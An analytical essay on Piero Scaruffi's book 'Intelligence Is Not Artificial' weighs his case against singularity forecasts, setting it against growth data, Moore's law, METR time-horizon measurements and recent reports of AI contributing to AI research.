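# Piero Scaruffi's "Intelligence Is Not Artificial" and its case against singularity forecasts

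## The book, the forecasts it disputes and how it was received

*Intelligence is not Artificial* is a book about artificial intelligence (AI) by Piero Scaruffi, an Italian-American writer who managed an AI research centre in the 1980s and 1990s. Its subtitle, *Why the Singularity is not coming any time soon*, is also its thesis. The singularity is a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than humans change the world faster than humans can follow or control. Scaruffi thinks that people who predict it overrate the achievements of AI and the uniqueness of the present age, and he worries more about people losing skills than about machines gaining them. The first version came out in 2013, when one of the most publicised feats of the new AI was a program that had learned to pick out cats in videos. He kept expanding the book until 2019, so all of it predates ChatGPT.

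### The forecasts

The idea is older than its name. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes any human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine by the end of the century. Scaruffi (2013), in *Why the Singularity is not Coming any Time Soon*, an essay that came before the book, quotes Good's best-known line, that this machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", but omits his proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

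Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" with a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected the creation of entities with more than human intelligence to cause a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, and wrote that he would be surprised if this change happened before 2005 or after 2030. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines smarter than humans by 2050. Good's deadline has passed, and Vinge's is about four years away.

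Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, is Scaruffi's main target. Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress feeds on itself and so grows exponentially across successive technologies. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and put the singularity in 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. Kurzweil sees the singularity largely as a merger, in which people connect their brains to computers and multiply their intelligence many times over. Scaruffi credits him with popularising the concept but describes the singularity as the arrival of machines so intelligent "that humans can neither control them nor understand them", which is closer to Vinge's version.

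Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, makes a different kind of case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the term for an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually all areas of thought. He argues that one with the wrong goals could be very dangerous and very hard to stop, but he gives no firm date for when superintelligence will arrive. An argument that the singularity is a long way off can refute Kurzweil's forecast, but it does much less to weaken Bostrom's argument, because he could accept a long wait and still want people to prepare.

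Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the whole range of cognitive tasks that humans can. AGI need not bring a singularity, because a machine could match people at all these tasks and then improve slowly. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) defines the singularity as the point at which a machine becomes able to redesign itself, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. Walsh notes that whether growth in intelligence counts as exponential depends on the scale, since the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He simply assumes that intelligence exists, that people can measure it, and that some reasonable scale is available.

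In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Scaruffi (2016) objects that intelligence has no agreed definition: "Ask one hundred psychologists and you will get one hundred different definitions". He dismisses "singularity" and "superhuman intelligence" as terms from coffee-house chatting. The complaint is fair up to a point, but if nobody can say what intelligence is, then Scaruffi cannot say, as he does, that progress towards it has been "negligible".

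### The author

Scaruffi was born in northern Italy in 1955, took a degree in mathematics at the University of Turin and joined the computer maker Olivetti in 1982. According to his résumé, he founded Olivetti's AI centre and managed it from 1985 to 1995, with 62 engineers in Italy and California. They worked on neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting many connections in response to examples), language processing, and knowledge-based or expert systems, which reason from rules that human specialists supply. He was a visiting scholar at Harvard and Stanford, and from 1999 to 2003 he was a senior architect at IntelliCorp, which he described in a 2013 essay as the first major AI start-up.

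Scaruffi was a veteran of an earlier AI boom, which he also criticizes in the essay. He writes that expert systems disappointed because the experts had little enthusiasm for building clones of themselves and the clones were not very reliable. In 2013 he judged that AI overall had been "so far, a colossal failure".

Scaruffi is best known for his writing on music. His website holds thousands of articles on rock and jazz, and in 2006 the *New York Times* ran a piece about it under the headline "The Greatest Web Site of All Time". He has also published several versions of a history of Silicon Valley since 2011, and he draws on that work when he explains his angle on AI by writing "i am a historian, not a futurist" (the lower case is his). He does make some predictions, however. In the 2013 essay he gives the year 3450 as a realistic date for an android that plays decent soccer, and in the 2016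 preface he predicts that smarter machines will create more jobs, and better-paid ones.

### The editions

| Date | Version |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | Essay, *Why the Singularity is not Coming any Time Soon* |
| 2013 | First edition of the book, under the title *Demystifying Machine Intelligence* |
| June 2016 | Revised edition under the present title, just under 300 pages, now a free download |
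| 2017 | First Chinese edition |
| April 2018 | Expanded edition |
| 2019 | Further expansion, about 500 pages, with the same ISBN as the 2018 edition |
| 2020 | Chinese translation of the expanded edition |

Scaruffi's dates for the book differ slightly. He says in the 2016 preface that he started it in September 2013, but his résumé gives 2012. Much of the material is older than September 2013. The February essay already has the opening chapter almost word for word, along with the attack on exponential growth and the remark that machines are not getting much smarter but people are getting less smart. It also refers readers to an earlier piece in his online newsletter, *Opinions on Science*, called "Artificial Intelligence and Brute Force", which discusses the cat program of June 2012. The *Bibliography of piero scaruffi* dates the first Chinese edition to 2018, but the book's web page gives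 2017, which fits better with the rest of his record.

In the 2016 revision, Scaruffi updated his example of new results but kept his conclusion that progress had been negligible. The blurb of his *Demystifying Machine Intelligence* mentions a machine that beat the world chess champion. The 2016 preface instead mentions machines that beat masters of go, a board game that took computers far longer to play at that level.

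The expanded edition of *Intelligence is not Artificial* (Scaruffi, 2018) marks nearly half of its roughly 200 chapters as new. Most of the additions trace the origins of machine translation, of the training methods behind neural networks, and of programs that generate images. Others discuss what Scaruffi calls "vast algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the rules and automated procedures that people now have to satisfy in daily life. That theme was more prominent by the next year, when *Intelligence is not Artificial* (Scaruffi, 2019) had a second subtitle, *Life in the Coming Age of Incredibly Stupid Machines*. Scaruffi explains there that he is afraid of stupid machines, not super-intelligent ones, and that he sees nothing wrong with truly intelligent machines, if anyone could make them.

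### Five reasons not to be afraid

The preface of 2016 boils the book down to five reasons for not fearing AI:

1. Most of the achievements of AI are not that impressive.
2. Most of the intelligence that machines display comes from the structured environment that humans build for them, that is, from surroundings so regular that acting in them takes little intelligence.
3. The accelerating progress that people perceive today is not unique in history.
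4. Non-human intelligence has always surrounded us. Animals do things that the cleverest humans cannot, and a clock measures time as no person can.
5. The future of human intelligence is a bigger worry than the future of machine intelligence.

Only some of these reasons count against the forecasts. The forecasts lose their support if AI has achieved little, if machines succeed mainly because their surroundings are orderly, and if earlier ages changed just as fast. Scaruffi emphasizes this argument in the chapter "Recap". He writes that belief in the early arrival of super-intelligent machines assumes staggering progress in AI and unprecedented acceleration in general, and he considers both to be "wild exaggerations". His points about animals and declining human skills could both be true and Kurzweil could still be right about 2045, since a dog's sense of smell, for example, is not evidence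 about when a machine will be able to do research.

Scaruffi's claim is narrower than the book's tone suggests. In a postscript on what he did not say, he denies having called AGI impossible. He thinks it requires "a major revolution in the field". He does not oppose the technology either. In the preface, he writes that people still die of diseases and in dangerous jobs, that ageing societies will need more help, and that he fears intelligent machines "will not come soon enough".

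### What he has said about language models

Five months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Scaruffi produced *Generative A.I. in Context* (2023), a long slide lecture in three parts about ChatGPT and language models generally, the programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Much of it follows on from the book. He attributes what is different about the new systems to "Bigger data + Computational speed", the same explanation he gave for the cat program. He calls most claims about AI-written code hype, and warns that chatbots make things up and can be dangerous "precisely because they are not intelligent" in the human sense. He is still mostly scornful of alarm about jobs, and asks how many drivers have lost their work after $100 billion of investment in self-driving cars, but he expects illustrators, designers and artists to lose theirs.

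Other slides contain claims that would have been hard to imagine in the book. "This method works", he writes, unlike the AI of his own generation, "that remains an unrealized utopia". He argues that predicting the next word is enough to produce sentences that match or surpass what people write, so perhaps a mind "is not such a special thing". He also writes that "we cloned the human mind, but not the human body". In 2013 he called progress in language processing since 1970 insignificant, and objected to singularity forecasts on the ground that no software could write other software. His 2023 list of turning points in computing ends with machines that read, write and program.

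He limits this large concession with a new argument that language models learn from humans, so they inherit human weaknesses and are "at best" equal to us. This would hold for a machine that could only imitate, but it does not hold for every training method. AlphaGo, the program that beat a go champion in 2016 and appears in the lecture's own timeline, began with records of human games and then improved by playing against itself.

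Scaruffi seems to have written no further books on the subject. His bibliography continues to 2025 with an update of the Silicon Valley history, a long poem and three books about California, but lists no further edition of *Intelligence is not Artificial*.

### Reception

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find in English, Italian or Chinese. Scaruffi chose three endorsements for a page headed "Praise". Mitch Altman, a virtual-reality pioneer who founded the San Francisco hackerspace Noisebridge, commends the book for cutting through propaganda. Eric Gordon, a consulting professor at Stanford and adviser to a venture firm, calls it a "well thought-out counterpoint" to prophecies about AI. John Law, a cofounder of the Burning Man festival, enjoys the "wet blanket reality" it throws over the self-importance of AI scientists. The page doesn't describe any of the three as an AI researcher,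 and they praise the book's attitude more than any particular argument.

Scaruffi found a larger audience in China. Two Chinese editions came out within about three years, the second from Posts & Telecom Press, and according to his résumé he has given dozens of lectures at major Chinese conferences since 2014. Jinxia Niu, a journalist at a Hangzhou magazine, interviewed him four times on AI alone. *Humankind 2.0* (Scaruffi, 2016) contains the English notes of these conversations, which he and Niu turned into a book for the Chinese market. This is evidence of demand for his work, but it gives little indication of whether anyone there tested his arguments.

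The most thorough response came from anonymous readers, who commented under the February 2013 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded in 2004. One reader thanked Scaruffi for "a fine bit of work". Others pointed out mistakes. Scaruffi had written "Murphy's law" where he meant Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He had also said that cars drive themselves only on well-marked roads, when autonomous vehicles had already raced off-road.

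A reader who signed as SHaGGGz went through the essay almost line by line. Scaruffi repeatedly used the example of a machine that can cross a street without a traffic light, and SHaGGGz objected that a task combining so many skills hides the progress in each of them. SHaGGGz added that people stop counting a skill as intelligence once machines master it. SHaGGGz also defended Kurzweil, arguing that his claim concerns information technology as a whole, so examples of single inventions levelling off do not refute it. Another participant defended Scaruffi, doubting that any meaningful measure could put windmills and electronics on one curve. The exchange was better than the endorsements, and Scaruffi does not seem to have joined it.

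No reply from Kurzweil, Bostrom or anyone close to them has come to light, apart from that discussion on the IEET site. Replies to Scaruffi's arguments therefore have to come from the wider dispute over the singularity, where better-known sceptics have made similar points. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of such forecasts, goes back to the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, who were arguing by the 1980s that intelligence and consciousness were too poorly understood to be built. Scaruffi cites McGinn with approval. The same history discusses Margaret Boden, whose short 2018 introduction to AI ends with a chapter on the singularity, mostly about the obstacles that believers overlook. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that talk of exponential growth in intelligence makes no sense without a way to measure it. Scaruffi's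 objection about definitions is nearly the same, so a reply to Kelly would also answer most of it.

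## Is technological progress accelerating as never before?

Kurzweil's dates for the singularity depend on his law of accelerating returns, which holds that technological change keeps speeding up. Scaruffi thinks the present feels uniquely fast because people know it better than they know the past. About a century ago, he writes, a single generation adopted the car, the airplane, the telephone, the radio and the record, while physicists developed relativity and quantum mechanics. He sees mostly refinement since the Second World War. For example, people still drive cars with four wheels and run in sneakers, a shoe from the 1920s.

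Economists have made this case with better data. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon found that growth in US total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, was only about a third as fast after 1970 as between 1920 and 1970. Scaruffi's medieval evidence is weaker. His list of novelties that transformed Europe in the 13th century exaggerates the pace of change by including older inventions such as the watermill and the stirrup. The Romans had watermills, and European riders had stirrups centuries before the 13th.

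Scaruffi also concedes more than his third reason suggests. He writes that "there is no question that progress has accelerated" with electrical tools and again with computers. He denies only that this acceleration is unique and that it will continue.

### How long exponential growth lasts

Scaruffi's best evidence is a collection of old growth figures, which are easier to compare as doubling times. The number of US radio stations grew from 5 in 1921 to 525 in 1923, which is 6.7 doublings in 24 months, or one every 3.6 months. The table gives doubling times for two more of his examples and for the growth in transistors per processor between an Intel model of 1971 and an Apple model of 2021.

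| What grew | From | To | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radio stations, 1921–23 | 5 | 525 | 6.7 | 3.6 months |
| US car output, 1903–16 | 11,200 | 1.5 million | 7.1 | 1.8 years |
| Telephones, 1876–99 | 3,000 | 1 million | 8.4 | 2.7 years |
| Transistors on a chip, 1971–2021 | 2,300 | 57 billion | 24.6 | 2.0 years |

Short doubling times have occurred before, and they are a poor predictor of future growth. If the number of US radio stations had kept growing at its 1921–23 pace, it would have reached 55,000 by 1925, but there were still fewer than 1,000 in 1940. Car output grew more than a hundredfold in the thirteen years to 1916, then only tripled in the next thirteen.

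But such cases don't support Scaruffi's conclusion that "Moore's law is nothing special". Transistor counts doubled more than 24 times at a nearly steady rate over half a century, and nothing on his list comes close. Most of his examples also measure how widely an invention had spread, while Moore's law describes how an invention improved. He says that the quality of old inventions also grew exponentially for a while, but gives no figures. He also says that US cable television grew from under a million subscribers in 1984 to over 50 million in 1989, but the first figure is wrong, because it already had tens of millions in 1984.

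He adds that forecasts of exponential growth have nearly always failed. His most striking example is a curve that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, which reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day passed last month with a little over 8 billion people alive. The curve was steeper than an exponential, which doubles at fixed intervals and never reaches infinity. In von Foerster's formula, the population doubles roughly every time the years left until the 2026 date halve. The formula gives about 5.5 billion people for 1993, which is almost exactly right, and 11 billion for 2010, when there were 7 billion. So a curve can fit the data for thirty years after publication and still be wrong. The error was visible earlier in the growth rate, which peaked in the 1960s.

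### Moore's law and Kurzweil's chart

Even if Moore's law continues to hold, it measures growth in transistor counts, not in intelligence. Scaruffi writes that "equating miniaturization to intelligence is like equating an improved wallet to wealth". He thinks computers today can do very few intelligent tasks that a 1950 computer could not have done with enough room and money. This is right in principle, because any general-purpose computer can run any program with enough memory and time, but it means little in practice. A machine from about 1950, running a thousand operations a second, would need hundreds of trillions of years to do the calculations that went into training GPT-4.

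Scaruffi also expected Moore's law to stop soon, and cited a 2016 statement from Intel that it would not push beyond 7-nanometre technology. Chipmakers including Intel have since gone well past that label, although by some industry estimates the cost per transistor has hardly fallen for a decade, as he warned it might. In the 2018 edition, Scaruffi adds that the most expensive desktop processors ran at about 4 gigahertz, some 200 times slower than a one-terahertz "computer chip" from the US defence research agency DARPA, but that device was an amplifier, not a processor. Clock speeds did level off in the mid-2000s, as he had noticed, and chipmakers then got further gains by putting several processor cores on each chip.

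Kurzweil relies on this pattern. His chart "Exponential Growth in Computing" plots how many calculations per second a thousand dollars could buy, from electromechanical tabulators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Scaruffi calls the chart bogus, likening it to comparing a windmill with a horse. Kurzweil replies that it is meant to span different technologies. In his account, each technology follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. As one flattens out, people have more reason to look for a successor, which starts a new S. Joined end to end, the S-curves make one long exponential. If so, SHaGGGz, a commenter on the IEET site, was right that single inventions levelling off do not refute Kurzweil. Scaruffi's own history includes an example of such a succession, with electric motors taking over from steam engines.

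The reply explains why people look for a successor technology, but not why they should find one on time. Jet airliners replaced propeller ones, but nothing faster has replaced them. Concorde retired in 2003, and airliners today fly no faster than those of around 1960. Computing has made several successful transitions to new technologies, which is good evidence about computing but rather thin evidence for a law of all technology.

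Scaruffi's other, better objection to the chart is that it leaves out algorithms. He says he would rather see one titled "Exponential Growth in Computational Math". Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI have since made something like it. They estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. By that measure, algorithms improved faster than chips.

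In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful case against expecting long runs of growth. He disputes the idea that self-improving machines will get smarter at an accelerating rate until they are far beyond us. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that there are several reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas get harder to find, so doubling the density of chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One slow step can hold up a whole process, and physics eventually limits growth. Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in some abilities, such as chess ratings.

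Walsh's point about scales counts against that last argument. A chess rating is logarithmic (a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one), so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The argument from ideas is harder to answer. Chips kept improving only because the industry kept adding researchers, and nobody can keep multiplying the number of human researchers by 18. Whether Thorstad is right about AI therefore depends on whether machines can do the research.

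### Machines that build better machines

Good's intelligence explosion needs machines that design better machines. Scaruffi replies that a similar loop has existed since about 1776, when James Watt's steam engines helped John Wilkinson make the steel for better steam engines. The metal was actually iron, and Wilkinson's great contribution was to bore cylinders more accurately than anyone before him, but the loop did exist. It sped up for a while, and then the electric motor made the steam engine obsolete.

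Scaruffi is right that a loop like this need not be exponential. Suppose that each improvement makes possible another one 80% as large. The improvements shrink toward zero, and their total approaches five times the first. At 120%, each improvement is larger than the last, and growth accelerates until something outside the loop stops it. Watt's engine could power a workshop but could not design a better engine, so people had to supply every new design. Scaruffi himself notes that machines have long built better machines, "but with human intermediaries designing the improvements". Good expected those intermediaries to disappear, so the steam engine provides little evidence about what happens without them.

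In 2016 this seemed remote to Scaruffi, because "we don't even have software that can write other software". Taken literally, that was false even then. Fortran, a programming language he mentions in the same chapter, has had a compiler since 1957 that writes machine code from people's instructions. He presumably meant software that can work out how a program should work, and that now exists too. In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic disclosed that its AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

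AI research involves deciding what to build as well as writing code, so Anthropic's September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, tries to measure the research too. Using ratings by the company's own models, it estimates that Claude led 26% of AI research and development there in August. The share had been 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, but Claude did not run any part of the work fully autonomously. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. The company's agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The agents' performance is also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace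 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in OpenAI's November figures they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

Scaruffi's human intermediaries are still there, but they do less and less of the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, examined whether this makes progress faster in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR mainly found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the difference. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found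 most informative.

A doubling of speed is also not yet an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into stages: better models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces better models. He thinks the speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra labour. The shortage could still limit progress later, and he considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". In terms of the example above, researchers now know that the loop is running, but not whether its figure is nearer 80% or 120%.

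### What machines could not do five years ago

Scaruffi used to challenge believers in accelerating machine intelligence by asking, "What can machines do today that they could not do five years ago?" In 2016 they cited phone cameras with higher resolution and apps that recognized cats, though he thought the apps did this badly.

This question is now easy to answer. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2021, had a time horizon of about nine seconds. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report time horizons of up to 27 hours for today's public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Today's models can therefore do many programming jobs that take a professional several days, which no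 machine could do in 2021.

The horizon is also growing faster than it used to. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues now put it at 3.6 months. The number of American radio stations doubled at the same rate in the early 1920s, so the speed alone is not remarkable. The number of doublings is more impressive. Going from nine seconds to 27 hours takes more than 13, nearly twice as many as for radio stations, though far fewer than under Moore's law.

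ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human working times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Working times for long tasks are often guesses. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Equal doublings on the chart also do not necessarily represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

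A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google recorded internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Models also did poorly on the new METR tests that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These findings limit what the trend proves, but they do not make Scaruffi's 2016 answer correct, because a model that falls well short of its benchmark score can still do a great deal that no model did in 2021.

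A different kind of measurement, of pretraining loss, appeared in November. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model first learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of this loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

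This break may have a cause other than AI doing research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) reports, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Broader capability indices do not show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

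The record fits Kurzweil's S-curves surprisingly well. The loss hardly moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, and Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's progress in those years almost entirely to later training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that several measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, although perhaps less where answers are hard to check. Pretraining stalled, later training and reasoning took over, and then pretraining began to improve again. Someone who watched only pretraining in 2025 would have concluded that the growth was over, much as Scaruffi did about earlier inventions.

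### Productivity

Scaruffi argues that if progress were accelerating across the whole economy, productivity growth would accelerate too. Instead, he says, it fell from 1.8% a year over forty years to 1.3% a year over the next thirty. Productivity doubles in 39 years at the earlier rate and in 54 at the later one. He doesn't say which country or measure the figures refer to.

Scaruffi suspects that cities deserve more of the credit for past growth than Moore's law does. He says Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West of the Santa Fe Institute showed that doubling a city's population raises its productivity by 130%. Most of that increase comes from the extra people. If twice as many people each produce 15% more, total output rises by 130%, but output per head rises by only 15%. Fifty years of growth at 1.3% a year nearly doubles output per head, and a city would have to become about 25 times as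 populous to match that. Moving from farms to cities can raise productivity in other ways, but the 130% figure is not enough to support his claim.

Scaruffi's broader point about productivity has held up well. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew by close to 3% a year in the boom from 1995 to 2005, by about 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, and by about 2% from 2019 to late 2025. The latest rate is a modest recovery to roughly the average since 1947. Three years after ChatGPT's release, productivity was still growing far more slowly than the AI trends.

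Productivity is slow to reflect new technology, though. Factories had electric motors from the 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David found that the big gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around the motors. Scaruffi himself writes that people need "decades and sometimes centuries" to take full advantage of a new technology. An intelligence explosion would begin in a handful of laboratories whose output is a tiny part of the economy, so it could be well under way before it showed up in national statistics.

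## Do computing power, data and orderly surroundings explain what machines achieve?

Scaruffi gives machines little credit for what AI can do, which he explains in two ways. The first is brute-force AI, his name for systems that succeed through computing power and large datasets rather than new ideas about intelligence. The second is the structured environment that people have built for the machines. If he is right, most of the progress comes from better chips, more data and clearer road markings, none of which brings a thinking machine much closer.

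### Brute force

Scaruffi's favourite example is the cat experiment of June 2012. Researchers from Google and Stanford used 16,000 processors to train a network with more than a billion connections on frames from YouTube videos, and it learned to pick out cats. Scaruffi is unimpressed that "16,000 of the fastest computers in the world" needed a few months to do what a kitten does in a split second, but the training took three days. He also writes that the cat recognizer learned from 1.2 million labelled images, but those were used to train a different system, built in Toronto the same year. The Google network learned without labels, and part of it came to respond to cat faces because YouTube has so many of them. By 2018 Scaruffi had removed the claim about labelled images but still wrote that the training took a few months.

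He is just as dismissive of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second to Kasparov's three, and IBM's engineers had studied his games while he knew nothing of the machine's. Scaruffi adds that later, stronger versions of Deep Blue only drew with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and with Kasparov in 2003. But IBM had retired Deep Blue by then, and the two men were playing commercial programs that ran on far less hardware. Better software had made up for much of the difference in computing power, and one of these programs, Deep Fritz, beat Kramnik in 2006, ten years before this edition of the book.

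Scaruffi thinks that cheap computing power holds AI back. He argues that slow machines forced researchers in the 1960s to be inventive, much as a fuel shortage in Britain led to Watt's steam engine. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton found that researchers who built their own understanding of chess, go or speech into a program did well for a while, then lost to simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power. The two men mostly agree about what happened. Scaruffi is disappointed because he wants AI to explain how minds work, but a forecast of what machines will do doesn't depend on whether they explain minds.

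### AlphaGo's electricity bill

Scaruffi compares the energy use of AlphaGo, which beat the go champion Lee Sedol, with that of a human brain. He estimates that the program's 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips consumed 440,000 "Watts per hour", against 20 for the brain. The unit should be watts, because a watt is already a rate, one joule per second. By his figures, AlphaGo used 22,000 times as much power as a brain.

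He seems to have assumed 200 watts for each of the 2,200 chips, but the number of chips is doubtful. According to Scientific American, AlphaGo played Lee on 48 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips designed for neural networks, and its stronger 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, needed only four. At 200 watts a chip, AlphaGo would use 480 times the power of a brain and AlphaGo Zero 40 times.

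These figures leave out training, which takes much more energy. Scientific American reports that AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess, go and the Japanese game shogi, used 5,000 TPUs to play against itself. Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Is a Master of Games* gives an estimate of about 200 watts for each, so together the chips drew about a megawatt. DeepMind (2018), the Google laboratory behind all these programs, says that AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program after four hours. In that time the chips would have used about four megawatt-hours, enough to run a human brain for 23 years, roughly the age of a young grandmaster. In go, AlphaZero needed 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, which took enough energy to run a brain for about 170 years.

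The machines waste energy, but much less than Scaruffi thought, and energy use is a poor measure of intelligence. A pocket calculator uses a tiny fraction of a watt and multiplies faster than a person. Scaruffi suggests that matching everything else a go master can do, from cooking to chatting about literature, might take more than the 15 terawatts that all nations consume. That is the power use of 34 million machines like the AlphaGo he describes, and the estimate only makes sense if every task needs its own machine.

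### One network, one task

In 2016 more or less every task needed its own neural network. Scaruffi wrote that "each neural network does one thing well", while a person uses the same brain for thousands of things. AlphaZero did not really change this. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the method as "fully generic", but DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so the one that mastered chess could not play go.

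Language models have disproved Scaruffi's idea that brute-force AI would need a separate program for every human skill. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, could translate, do simple sums or answer trivia after seeing a few examples in its instructions, without further training. In 2022 DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, describing pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm, though it did many of them poorly. Today's chatbots do a wider range of tasks much better, and the same model can write a program, translate a letter and explain a photograph.

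His complaint that machines learn slowly has lasted longer. In 2018 Scaruffi cited research by Pedro Tsividis and colleagues showing that people learn Atari games in minutes, while DeepMind's program needed hundreds of hours. Three years later, EfficientZero needed only two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games to beat the average human score on the set. People still learn faster, probably because they already know what a ladder or a key is for.

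### Old algorithms, new datasets

Scaruffi argues that new ideas do not explain what machines achieve. In each of his examples, an old technique suddenly does very well once somebody supplies a large dataset and faster processors.

| Success | Old technique | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | NegaScout, a way of searching through moves (1983) | 700,000 chess games by masters (1991) |
| Watson, IBM's quiz-show winner, 2011 | Mixture of experts, networks that specialize (1990) | 8.6 million documents (2010) |
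| Image recognition, 2012 | Convolutional networks, which filter images in layers (1980) | ImageNet, a million labelled images (2009) |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning, which learns the value of each action (1989) | Arcade Learning Environment (2013) |

Going by these dates, the successes came on average 23 years after the techniques but only three years after the data. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross had published much the same list and drawn the same conclusion in January 2016.

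The last row does not belong in the list. The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets a program play games, not a collection of games that people have played, so DeepMind's player produced its own data. The list also dates each success by its oldest ingredient. According to Scaruffi's own history of the field, the image recognizers of 2012 used a component from 2011 and a training method that Yann LeCun first applied to such networks in 1989.

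Scaruffi predicted from this pattern that the next breakthrough in deep learning would come from a new large dataset, not from "a new conceptual discovery". A year later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Earlier networks processed a sentence one word at a time, while a transformer processes all the words at once, so thousands of chips can share the work. It also learns how much each word matters to the meaning of the others.

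The transformer needed data too, so Scaruffi was half right. He had expected doctoral students to compile the next dataset by hand, but GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion word fragments, most of them from web text that people had written for other purposes. The new design mattered as well. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the switch to transformers explains most of the gain in training efficiency they could account for between 2012 and 2023. They also found that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power.

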